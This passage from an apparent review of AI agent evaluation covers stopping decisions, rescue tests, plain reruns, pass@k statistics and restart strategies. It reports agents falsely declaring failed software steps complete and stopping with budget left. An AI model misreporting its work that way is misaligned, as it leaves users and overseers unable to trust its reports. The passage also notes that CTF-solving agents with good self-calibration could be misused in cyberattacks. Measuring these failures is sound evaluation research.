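Changing the prompt mostly changed when the agents stopped, not their reason for stopping. When the prompt stated the budget, the smaller models answered more questions, but usually with their last permitted action. Doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth without raising success. A written instruction to answer after five useless results in a row worked only partly, and on only two of the four open models. But a rule in the harness that left answering as the only option after five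 such results raised average success by 3 to 10 percentage points for the open models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Someone looking only at the success rate would not have learned any of this. Stating the budget raised Qwen2.5-7B's average success from 19% to 33%, while the enforced rule raised it only to 24%, because this model's main problem was answering too early.

Most of these models are small, and the result may weaken as models improve. Without help, only Claude Sonnet 5 followed the evidence even partly in deciding when to stop, and it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it.

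These results seem to conflict with those of Barkan and colleagues, whose models acted sensibly on their estimates. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering at once. One likely reason is that Barkan and colleagues presented an explicit choice with a stated price, whereas an agent in the middle of a search has to notice that it has a choice. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also showed the smaller models a running count of useless results at every step and asked them to weigh continuing against answering, and the models still did not use the evidence to decide when to stop.

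### Giving the agent a way to ask for help

Larger coding agents show the same gap on longer tasks. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduce ImpasseBench, which places obstacles in software repair tasks that are otherwise solvable. For example, the source folder might be read-only, so that only someone with higher privileges can restore access. For each obstacle, they specify which observations and recovery attempts are enough to show that the agent needs help. With the read-only folder, the agent has enough evidence once it has had an edit refused, seen that the system administrator owns the folder and failed to change the permissions. An automatic check marks the step at which each run reaches that point.

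The researchers tested eight models with a budget of 80 steps. On obstacles that required outside help, 98.6% of runs collected enough evidence, after an average of seven or eight steps. Yet 33.5% of runs used up the whole budget. After reaching the evidence, agents made an average of 39 more tool calls, and only about a fifth of runs ended within ten steps. The harness let agents stop honestly by submitting their work marked as unverified.

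Chen and colleagues then added a tool for requesting human help, with instructions to use it for persistent faults that the agent could not fix. In matched pairs of runs that both reached the evidence, the share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the number of tool calls after reaching the evidence fell from 39 to about 17. The agents reached the evidence at almost exactly the same step as before, so the tool changed what they did with their findings.

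The averages hide large differences between models. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 hit the limit 73 percentage points less often with the tool. OpenAI's two GPT-5.6 models had never hit it without the tool, but they also stopped sooner with it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely hit the limit either, because it usually submitted unverified work. It asked for help in only 20% of the runs where it needed to.

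None of this made a failed task succeed, because the agent could not remove the obstacle and the run ended when it asked for help. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues let the agent continue after asking. They gave Qwen3-Coder-30B a harness that detected the telltale pattern of errors and reminded the agent to review what work was still possible. If the agent asked for help, a script removed the obstacle and the agent carried on. The reminder raised requests for help from 16% to 43% of blocked runs, and successful repairs from 8% to 22%. The same help was available without the reminder, so the extra repairs came from the agent asking more often, and it had been able to do them once the obstacle was gone.

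### Whether a small fix shows that an ability was missing

If one added tool or sentence removes a failure, it's natural to conclude that no ability was missing. The help tool gave the agents no information about the fault and did not change the model's weights. Harding and Sharadin's definition also allows modest background conditions such as a help button. Kimi K2.5's results fit this conclusion best. With the tool, it stopped far more often at obstacles it could not remove, and its success on temporary faults, which a retry would clear, did not change. It could evidently distinguish the two kinds of problem but had lacked a clear way to act on the difference.

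The opposite view is that the agent lacked the ability to stop without a prompt, and that this ability matters to anyone who leaves an agent to work alone. A fix may also change how readily an agent stops without improving its judgement. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the OpenAI models, asked for help in nine runs where the fault would have cleared after two failed calls, and it delivered no repair in those runs. Its success rate on temporary faults fell from 70% to 64%. An agent that quits more often will look better on hopeless tasks even if its judgement is no better. To show that a fix has revealed an ability to pace, an evaluator needs to test the agent on tasks where it should stop and on tasks where it should continue.

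Who makes the decision after the fix also matters. The help tool leaves the choice to the agent, but the enforced rule of Zhang and colleagues removes it. Results under the rule show that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer 114 questions, but are no evidence that the model could decide when to stop searching. The experimenters supplied some of the agent's skill by choosing a threshold of five for a tool that recovered after at most three failures. When recovery came later, the rule sometimes made the agent give up just before it.

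If an agent succeeds after a small fix, that is good evidence that it could do the underlying task. It is weaker evidence that the agent could manage its own effort, and no evidence of that if the harness had to decide how much effort to spend. The second view is therefore right that pacing is an ability, but an agent that paced itself badly may still have been able to solve the problem.

### What users and risk assessors need to count

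A company pays for a coding agent as it runs. If the agent spends 70 steps on a folder it cannot write to, the company bears the cost even if a better harness would have prevented the waste. The company should test the agent in the harness it plans to use and count bad pacing as a failure. If it can add a help tool, it should test the agent again with the tool and include temporary faults in that test, since an agent that hands over tasks too early creates work for the staff.

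Anyone assessing a model's risks has to consider people who will change the harness, since it takes little effort to add a tool, a sentence in the prompt or a rule that forces an answer. If the model can carry out a dangerous task after such a change, the assessor should count the ability as present, even if the model could not have paced itself. The assessor should be more cautious about a fix that depends on knowing the solution, because an attacker may not know it. The reminder in ImpasseBench did not require that knowledge, since it relied only on errors and recovery attempts that appeared during the run.

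Skill at pacing can also make an agent more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues note that a failed action in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict its failures has more potential for misuse. The models they tested were overconfident, which limited that risk, but the researchers warn that calibration could improve quickly. An assessor who always adds the best available harness would miss such an improvement, because the harness would already be making the decisions the model had learned to make. Risk assessments therefore need to measure how well the agent manages its effort unaided, as well as its score with a harness.

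## The view that giving up is usually a sign of being stuck

An agent that stops early and reports that it cannot go on may be right, in which case it stopped because it lacked the ability to continue. Benkraouda and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence for this view.

The view is plausible even without experiments on stopping. Models tend to overrate their chances, so one that gives up probably has good grounds. Many failures also show no sign that the agent tried too little. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, examined 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on 500 software repairs. All the agents failed on 55 of the repairs, 12 of which needed a change of at most ten lines in one file. The best agents found the right file in all 12 cases, but in ten they misjudged where or how widely to change the code, often patching a symptom rather than its cause. Their patches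 passed the tests they had written, so letting them work longer would probably not have helped.

Sometimes retrying doesn't help either. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested three kinds of retry on each of 24 failed attempts at a hard bolt-unscrewing level. One began with no memory of the failure, one with the agent's history, and one with the agent's own structured account of what had gone wrong and what to try next. None of the 72 retries completed the level. In a follow-up with three models, none of the 54 retries completed it, and at least 12 of the 18 in each condition ended in the same failure as before. These retries had a limit of 300 seconds and covered a single level, but the results are what one would expect from an agent that is stuck.

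### Where reverse-engineering runs go wrong

Benkraouda and colleagues tested nine models on 88 challenges: 27 from picoCTF, a competition for high school students, and 61 from the harder NYU-CTF. In their harness, a planner sets the strategy and directs one or more executors, which run the commands.

They divided the work into eight stages, from identifying the file type to capturing the flag. Fixed rules detect the stages that leave a trace, such as running a disassembler. A language model judges the stages that require understanding. It isn't shown whether the run succeeded, and it must quote evidence for every stage it credits. A human expert who labelled 15 runs agreed with 94% of the verdicts.

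On NYU-CTF, the agent understood the program's control flow, meaning the branches that decide what it does next, in 54% of both solved and failed runs. At the next stage, it recognised the core algorithm in 76% of solved runs but only 46% of failed ones. The gap was about as wide for stating the conditions a valid input must meet (49% against 19%) and for building a program to find one (81% against 54%). Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that failed agents recover the structure of the program but cannot understand the details.

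The pattern was reversed on picoCTF, where agents recognised the algorithm in 95% of failed runs but only 77% of solved ones. Many of these challenges have shortcuts that avoid the full analysis. Models have also memorised some answers. Claude Opus 4.7 could recite 7.4% of the picoCTF flags from the descriptions alone.

The stage a run reached doesn't explain why it got no further, because an agent that quits too soon will miss the later stages whether or not it could have reached them. The solved and failed runs also come largely from different challenges, so part of the gap may reflect how hard the algorithms were to recognise. More than half of the failed NYU-CTF runs did build a solver, so many of them got past reading the program and still failed.

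In successful runs, the agents tended to move from reading the program to writing a script. In failed runs, they repeated commands and analysed the whole program again. An agent might do this because it has no idea how to proceed, or because it keeps rereading when it could write the script.

### What happened when the limits changed

Benkraouda and colleagues ran rescue tests to find out whether failed agents could have done better. For each test, they took failures that had ended in a particular way and relaxed the corresponding limit. The numbers of solved challenges below are calculated from the rates they report.

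| Model | Change | Failures rerun | Solved | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Persistence setting | 47 | 7 | 15% |
| Codex | Persistence and no-give-up settings | 41 | 4 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Budget raised from $3 to $5 | 28 | 4 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | Budget raised from $3 to $5 | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| GPT-5 | Planning rounds raised from 30 to 50 | 9 | 1 | 11% |

They infer "a competence limit rather than a resource limit". The results do count against the idea that most of these agents would have found the flag if pressed a little further. Codex provides the clearest evidence, because it gave up in almost all of its failures, and pressing it to continue turned few of them into successes.

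The tests are too limited to establish that these failures reflect a competence limit. The groups are small, and one success in nine is compatible with a true rescue rate from about 2% to over 40%. For the 28 Opus failures, the range is about 6% to 31%. The budget also rose by only two thirds, from $3 to $5, while AISI's comparisons raised it as much as 20-fold. Later steps usually cost more because the agent has to reread a longer history, so the extra $2 probably bought less than two thirds more work.

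When only one limit was changed, some runs stopped at another. When Codex could no longer give up easily, the runs this didn't rescue ended at the cap on planning rounds. When GPT-5 had more rounds, it ran out of money. Removing one obstacle was not enough in these runs, but because they were cut off, they don't show what either agent would have done with every obstacle removed.

Some prompts also raised the solve rate without adding any knowledge of reverse engineering. One of these, ReAct, has the agent write out its reasoning before each action. All four models that tried it solved more NYU-CTF challenges than they did with the standard prompt. Opus 4.7 gained only 1.7 percentage points, but GPT-5.4 rose from 33.9% to 45.8%. GPT-5.4's net gain equals 18% of the challenges it had failed, which is more than any of the rescue tests achieved. The size of that gain is uncertain because it amounts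 to seven challenges out of about 60, with one run of each.

Agents using ReAct or Reflexion, the two prompting methods that did best overall on these challenges, analysed the whole program again about a third as often and checked candidate answers more. If that change is why they solved more, at least some of the original failures came from allocating effort badly. Most of the failures remained, however, and a competence limit is the more natural explanation for those.

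### Why failures need a plain rerun

Agents are partly random, so an agent may solve a task on a second run that it failed on the first, even if nothing has changed. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving each of 50 tasks. It will fail about 40 of them, and if it tries those 40 again, it will solve about eight. An evaluator who had raised the budget before the second run might attribute all eight successes to the larger budget.

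A rescue test therefore needs a control, in which the evaluator reruns the same failures unchanged. The effect of the change is the difference between the two rates:

rescue effect = share solved with the change − share solved in an unchanged rerun

If 6 of 40 failures succeed with a larger budget and 5 of 40 succeed in a plain rerun, the success rates are 15% and 12.5%. The larger budget then explains at most one of the six successes, and that one could easily be due to chance. With 40 reruns in each group, the margin of error on the 2.5-point difference is about 15 points either way. An evaluator would need roughly 220 reruns in each condition to reliably detect a rise from 12.5% to 22.5%.

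The control has to use the failed tasks, because the agent's overall solve rate is too high a baseline for them. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) shows that when tasks differ in difficulty, the easier ones tend to be solved earlier and drop out, leaving a harder mix for each further attempt. A low rescue rate therefore comes partly from rerunning only failures, and would appear even if the agent had some chance of solving every task.

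*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the control matters by giving three versions of a small model a second attempt at software repairs they had failed. In one condition the model saw its failed patch and the error messages, and in the other it started again without either.

| Version of the model | Solved with feedback | Solved in a plain rerun | Rescue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
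| Original | 11.6% | 13.7% | −2.1 points |
| Trained on separate attempts | 15.7% | 18.6% | −2.9 points |
| Trained to recover from failures | 19.0% | 17.0% | +2.0 points |

Feedback helped only the version that had learned to use it, and the other two did better with a fresh start. Without the control, feedback would have appeared to fix between a ninth and a fifth of the failures.

Planning can have a large effect even when compared with plain retries. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) let agents retry failed computer tasks up to five more times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 157 simple web tasks on its first attempt. Plain retries solved 76 of them. When a language model reviewed the failures and planned how to use the remaining attempts, the agent solved 118. The review and planning therefore added about 27 percentage points, a little over a third of the 75% success rate that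 would be credited to them without the comparison.

Benkraouda and colleagues ran each model once per challenge and setting, so they report no reruns of unchanged challenges. Their memorisation test is a rough substitute. They took challenges that a model had solved, changed only the name or the wording of the description, and ran them again. On NYU-CTF, Opus 4.7 lost about 8% of its solves, Codex 13% to 19%, and GPT-5 25% to 30%. The researchers attribute the losses to reliance on surface cues, but some may be due to chance.

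If chance causes losses among solved challenges, it must also cause rescues among failed ones. If an agent solves a challenge with probability *p*, two identical runs go from success to failure with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and from failure to success with the same probability, so on average a plain rerun gains as many challenges as it loses. If all of GPT-5's losses were due to chance, a plain rerun would have rescued 16% to 19% of its NYU-CTF failures, more than the 10% that succeeded with a larger budget. The same calculation gives about 7% for Opus and 5% to 7% for Codex, roughly half of their measured rescues. These figures are probably too high, because the new names and descriptions must have caused some of the losses. Even so, the true effect of relaxing the limits could be well below 10%, and for GPT-5 it could be zero.

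A smaller effect would strengthen the case that the agents did not fail for lack of budget or persistence. But it would weaken the case that the rescued challenges were beyond the agents' ability, because the agent would have solved those without any change.

If the change being tested is a larger budget, the plain reruns should also cost as much in total as the longer runs. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) finds that an agent's costs grow faster than its number of steps. For the same total cost, several fresh attempts can be more likely to succeed than one long run. An agent that fails a task in a longer run may therefore still solve it in a few short ones.

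### Taking away the option to stop

The clearest evidence against the view comes from *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an older OpenAI experiment that asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with up to 12 hours for each. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, either claiming to be done or reporting a problem it couldn't solve.

The researchers then built a version of the agent that could not end its run before time ran out. OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, and its smaller o3-mini from 2.6% to 8.5%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. These changes are unlikely to be due to chance, since the researchers ran every paper again and the standard errors are all below one point.

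However, Starace and colleagues removed early stopping and also added prompts that told the agent to work in small steps, so the gains may come as much from better planning as from longer work. Claude's score fell, and the prompts are the most likely reason, because Claude had rarely stopped early and so had little to gain from losing the option. They suspect that Claude would have beaten o1 if they had removed early stopping and left the prompts alone.

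Whatever the mix of causes, o1 could do much more than its first score showed, but it then seemed to reach a limit. It scored 26.0% with 36 hours instead of 12, and on a subset of papers it made most of its progress in the first hour. An agent can stop too soon and still be close to the most it can do.

Scoring may partly explain the difference from reverse engineering. A replication earns credit for each part that works, so an agent stuck on one experiment can move to another. A reverse-engineering challenge has one flag, and an agent that can't understand the core algorithm may have nothing else useful to do. Forcing an agent to continue should therefore help more on tasks with many separable parts.

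Earlier tests had also shown agents leaving time unused. *MLE-bench* (2024) gave agents 75 machine-learning competitions and told them to improve their scores for a full 24 hours. With two general-purpose harnesses, agents often ended early, sometimes within minutes. A third harness kept prompting the model to improve its solution until time ran out. When all three ran GPT-4o, the third won medals in 8.7% of attempts, against 4.4% and 0.8% for the others. But its designers had built it for this kind of competition, so its higher score can't be attributed to persistence alone.

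The same harness also ran for 100 hours. GPT-4o won many of its medals in the first few hours and then slowly added more. The total occasionally fell, because the harness sometimes chose the wrong solution as its best.

Current models still stop early. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, long software projects divided into steps of two to four hours. Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no shortcomings. In another 26%, it listed specific failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

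The "stuck" view fits only one of these two ways of stopping early. An agent that lists what is missing and stops may have run out of ideas. An agent that believes it has finished isn't stuck, though it may lack the ability to see its own mistakes. Zeng and colleagues found that successful runs more often checked the work against something independent, such as an official test suite or the original program, while failed runs relied on tests that shared the agent's misreading of the task. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished needs a better check before more time would help.

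Zeng and colleagues say that their runs cannot show whether a larger budget would help, because failing agents seldom use up the budget they have. A rescue test would have to change the stopping decision, for example by sending an agent back to work on the gaps it had listed. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the 26% were stuck or quit too soon.

### Quick successes and slow failures

The timing of successes seems to support the idea that persistence is useless. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early system for software repair, reports that its agents "succeed quickly and fail slowly". With GPT-4 Turbo, successful runs took a median of 12 steps and $1.21, while unsuccessful ones took a mean of 21 steps and $2.52. About 93% of successful runs submitted before exhausting their budget, compared with 69% of all runs. The developers concluded that a larger budget was unlikely to help much.

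Comparing a median with a mean probably exaggerates the gap, because a few very long runs pull a mean upwards. More fundamentally, this pattern appears whether or not the failed agents are stuck. An agent with a 10% chance of finishing at each step and a limit of 20 steps would succeed in about 88% of its runs, after seven steps on average, and every failure would take the full 20. It would succeed quickly and fail slowly, yet another 20 steps would solve about 88% of the failures. Another agent might solve 88% of its tasks in the same time and be unable to solve the rest. Both would produce the same figures up to the limit, because the runs end before any later success could happen.

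The success rate among runs still going as they approach the limit is more informative. In the example, it stays at 10% per step. In Benkraouda and colleagues' results, it clearly fell, since 70% of solves came within two minutes and 85% within five, while failed NYU-CTF runs lasted a median of 12 minutes. This is better evidence that long runs were not making progress. But the rate also falls if runs on easy challenges finish first, and the hard challenges that remain may only need more time.

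Some successes come late, as in AISI's hacking tests with large budgets. In *SWE-smith* (2025), a model trained for software repair took about 25 steps on average when it succeeded, but it solved 31 tasks after 40 or more steps.

Another reason run length is a poor sign of being stuck is that it also depends on how hard the task is. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed coding runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção also found longer failed runs for all 19 of their agents when they compared each agent's runs across different tasks. When they compared different agents on the same task, the result reversed, and successful runs averaged 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failures. Failed runs were longer in the first comparison because agents both work longer and fail more often on hard tasks. The reversal doesn't prove that extra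 steps cause success, since the agents that worked longer on a given task may have been better.

### What a rescue test can establish

A successful rescue shows that the agent can solve the task under the new conditions. Showing that the change caused the success requires a comparison with reruns where nothing was changed. The kind of change also matters, because an error message from the grader might give the agent information about the answer, while more time does not. If two things changed together, as in PaperBench, the rescue shows that the failure was avoidable but not which change prevented it.

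A failed rescue shows only that this change, at this size, was not enough. It becomes evidence of missing ability as the evaluator rules out other explanations by making the increase large, relaxing the other limits at the same time and trying different approaches. The number of attempts also matters, because even the 24 straight failures in one condition of *LongPuzzleBench* are compatible with a success rate of up to about 12%.

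One remedy can miss many tasks that an agent is able to solve. Bai and colleagues tested agents on simulated household tasks and varied how often the agents saw notes on their earlier failures. Of 58 tasks that the agent had failed at first, it solved 33 under the best of five settings and 49 across all five. Some of the additional 16 must be luck, since five settings give an agent more chances than one, but the agent was still able to solve them.

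When a change makes an agent perform worse, the drop is only weak evidence about the agent's ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in PaperBench fell from 21.0% to 16.1% after such a change, but the model had already shown it could reach 21.0%. The same remedy can also help one model and hurt another. On a simulated shopping site, written reflections on earlier failures raised GPT-5.4 nano's success within six attempts from 39% to 55%, but lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's from 50% to 46%. Persistence can also do harm if an agent keeps changing an answer that is already good.

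An ordinary rescue test cannot detect this harm because it reruns only the tasks that the agent failed. To find it, the evaluator must also apply the change to tasks that the agent solved, and compare how many it then fails with how many it fails in a rerun without the change.

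## Does success in another run show that the agent had the ability?

If an agent fails a task and then solves it in an unchanged rerun, the first failure was avoidable. The agent may have made a poor decision the first time, its ability may be unreliable, or the success may have been luck. To tell these apart, an evaluator first needs to know how often the agent succeeds, and one rerun gives almost no information about that.

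### Any success and every success

Evaluators who run a task several times often report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task in each run, it has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 runs. An evaluator who runs the agent once will therefore probably record a failure, while one who runs the same agent 20 times will probably record a success.

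The strict counterpart is pass^k, the probability that all *k* runs succeed:

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has a pass@5 of 99.999% and a pass^5 of 59%.

The evaluator doesn't know *p*, and putting the observed success rate into the first formula gives an answer that is too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an estimator without this bias. After *n* runs with *c* successes,

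pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The fraction is the share of such choices that contain no success. Suppose an agent solves a task in one of ten runs. Half of all possible sets of five runs include the successful one, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%, while the first formula with a 10% success rate gives 41%. The difference shrinks as runs accumulate. With 50 successes in 200 runs, the example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), both methods put pass@10 between 94% and 95%. The same reasoning gives C(c, k) / C(n, k) as the estimate of pass^k. Neither estimator works for a *k* larger than the number of runs.

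A benchmark average doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. Two agents can both average 10% on single runs if one always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, while the other has a 10% chance on every task. With 20 runs per task, the first agent still solves only 10% of the tasks, while the second solves about 88% at least once. Only the first agent's failures look like missing ability.

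Real models fall between the two. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one of many samples solves. Coverage kept growing as the number of samples increased by four orders of magnitude, often in proportion to the logarithm of that number. On a set of software repairs, one open model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. If all the repairs had been equally hard for the model, coverage would have climbed quickly and levelled off near 100%. The slow climb suggests that success rates differ enormously between problems, and that the model solves some only once in hundreds of tries. METR cites an extreme case, DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode, which solved close to 0% of problems with one attempt, over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million.

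### When luck is enough

An agent that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten runs. One success in ten is therefore no evidence of ability, and the evaluator has to compare the number of successes with what guessing would produce. Guessing produces an average of 2.5 right answers in ten runs, and six or more only about 2% of the time.

Most agent tasks are much harder to solve by guessing. An agent has almost no chance of guessing a flag of twenty random characters, so even one success in a thousand runs needs another explanation. Guessing is easier if the harness lets the agent submit many answers and shows whether each is right, because the agent can then make all its guesses in a single run.

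An agent can also succeed by recalling a published answer or finding a shortcut around the problem. Running the agent again doesn't reveal this, because a memorised flag is likely to be right every time, which makes pass^k high too.

### What a row of failures rules out

Suppose an agent fails all *n* runs of a task. The usual 95% upper bound on its true success rate is the rate at which *n* straight failures would still happen 5% of the time:

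p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger *n*, this is close to 3/*n*. The table's last column gives the chance that an agent with that success rate would solve the task at least once in 20 more runs.

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in 20 more runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 45% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 3% | 45% |
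| 300 | 1% | 18% |

An agent that fails ten times in a row may therefore still have a near-certain chance of solving the task at least once in 20 more runs. Few evaluators can run a long task 300 times, so they can seldom rule out that the agent would occasionally solve it.

Failures across a whole benchmark support a firmer conclusion. If an agent fails ten runs on each of 50 tasks, its average success rate over those tasks is very unlikely to exceed 0.6%. Any one task could still have a success rate of up to 26%, but only if the agent has almost no chance on the others.

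The bound also applies only to the harness and budget that the evaluator used. A hundred failures at 1 million tokens do not show that the agent would fail with 5 million. The harness includes settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Some evaluators set it to zero. The agent then tends to repeat the same attempt, so ten failures are weak evidence of what it would do at a higher temperature.

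### One long run or several short ones

Since several runs can succeed where one fails, an agent can also fail by using its whole token budget on a single attempt. Suppose one long run solves a task 40% of the time, and a run a fifth as long solves it 15% of the time. Five short runs use the same number of tokens as the long run and solve the task at least once 56% of the time. The average number of tokens used per success equals that of 2.5 long runs if the agent makes long attempts, and about 1.3 long runs if it makes short ones.

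Splitting the budget into shorter runs helps when the chance of success falls as a run goes on. In the example, a run has a 15% chance of success in the first fifth of its budget. For runs that are still going, the chance in each later fifth averages about 8%, so starting over gives a better chance of success than continuing. If the chance were the same in every fifth, splitting would make no difference. If the task needs a minimum amount of work, as AISI's power law implies for long tasks, short runs may never finish, and splitting would then waste the whole budget.

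The 56% also depends on someone being able to recognise the successful run. An agent that picks one of the five answers at random is right only 15% of the time. To match the long run, it would have to pick a correct answer in at least 72% of the cases where one exists. Choosing which answer to submit is itself difficult. Brown and colleagues found that without an automatic checker, common ways of choosing, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred samples while coverage kept rising.

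Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993), in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*, worked out when to restart a search whose running time varies by chance and whose answer, once found, is certainly correct. Let *T* be the time a run needs and *t* the point at which the searcher gives up and starts again. Each attempt takes E[min(T, t)] on average, and the searcher needs 1 / P(T ≤ t) attempts on average, so the expected total time is

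E[min(T, t)] / P(T ≤ t)

If the searcher knows how running times are distributed, the best policy is to use the same cutoff for every run, chosen to minimise the average total time. Suppose 20% of runs find a good approach and finish in one hour, and the other 80% take 20 hours. Letting every run finish takes 16.2 hours on average, while restarting any run that hasn't finished after an hour takes an average of five hours in total.

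A searcher who doesn't know the distribution can use runs of lengths 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where every second run of a given length is followed by one twice as long. Luby and colleagues proved that the expected time of this sequence is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, and that no searcher who doesn't know the distribution can guarantee a much better time.

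The result applies only partly to agents. It assumes that a restart discards everything, whereas an agent can keep files and notes from an abandoned attempt. These may help, but they can also lead the agent to repeat the mistake that made the first attempt fail. This may be why two of the model versions in *FC-SWE* did better with a fresh start.

In METR's *RE-Bench* (2024), an early case of splitting a time budget between runs, Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave agents and human experts seven open-ended machine-learning research problems. The agents could divide their total time into many independent runs, and their best score counted. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts narrowly overtook them at eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours spread over several attempts.

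The agents of 2024 gained more from starting again than from working longer on one attempt, so an evaluator who gave them one eight-hour run would have underestimated them. But restarts did not make up for their difficulty in building on earlier work, so they fell behind as the budget grew. Many short runs can show that an agent can do whatever fits into a short run, but not that it can sustain a long project.

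In most tests the evaluator decides whether to restart, so METR treats taking the best of several runs as part of the harness. If an agent fails its one permitted run but would have succeeded if given five short ones, the evaluator allocated the budget badly. The agent's strategy is at fault only if the agent could have dropped its approach and started again within the run.

### The dispute over pass@k as a measure of limits

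Some researchers use pass@k with a very large *k* to find out what a model can do at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that average scores underestimate a model that fails a hard problem in a few tries but would solve it in more. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model by rewarding it when a program confirms its final answer.

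The trained models did better than the original (base) models on a single try, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem. In one training run, success on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries fell.

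A hypothetical example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each try, while its trained version has an 80% chance on three quarters of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one try per problem, the trained version solves 60% of the problems on average and the base model solves 5%. With about 27 tries, both solve about 75%. With 128 tries, the base model solves nearly all of them, while the trained version is still at 75%.

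Yue and colleagues conclude that training mostly taught the models to find solutions they could already produce, and narrowed the range of problems they could solve. If so, many of the base models' failures were more like bad choices among available approaches than missing ability.

A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, it did so for five of six, excluding one ambiguous case. Their programming results followed the same pattern, and a guessed program has almost no chance of passing every test. They concede that random tokens would eventually produce a correct answer too, but consider 128 or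 1,024 tries realistic.

Others dispute the measure or the conclusion. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count a try as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on competition mathematics however many tries they allowed. This result challenges Yue and colleagues' curves more than it challenges their reading of individual solutions, because the curves count every correct answer, even those reached by faulty reasoning, while Yue and colleagues read solutions to only a few dozen problems. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks and found that it could solve some tasks that the base model failed in every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize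 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its base.

The replies suggest that the narrowing results from particular training methods and is not a general law. They leave open whether one success in a thousand tries counts as an ability. Harding and Sharadin require reliable success under some set of background conditions. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries meets that requirement if the conditions include several thousand tries and a perfect checker, but then much of the success is due to the search and the checker. Price also matters, because one such success would cost about $10,000 at $10 a run, the approximate average in AISI's large-budget cyber tests.

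### How consistent current agents are

Agents often succeed at a task in one run and fail it in the next. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and in files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only the 26 airline tasks that an earlier review had found free of errors.

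They define outcome consistency for *N* tasks as

C = (1/N) Σ (2p̂ᵢ − 1)²

where *p̂ᵢ* is the share of runs that succeeded on task *i*. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. Consistency was low for every model, and accuracy had improved much faster over 24 months than reliability. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary by the same team, describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as substantial for all models.

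The true inconsistency is probably somewhat worse than the measure suggests. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeded by coin flip would score 0.2 on average rather than 0, because five flips can't split evenly. Rabanser and colleagues also set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, which removes one large source of variation, but small numerical differences in the computation still changed outcomes.

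Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. Agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their token use for the same task varied widely, especially on GAIA. We would expect this if agents allocated effort haphazardly, but it doesn't show that poor allocation caused the failures, because the measure of resource use covers only successful runs.

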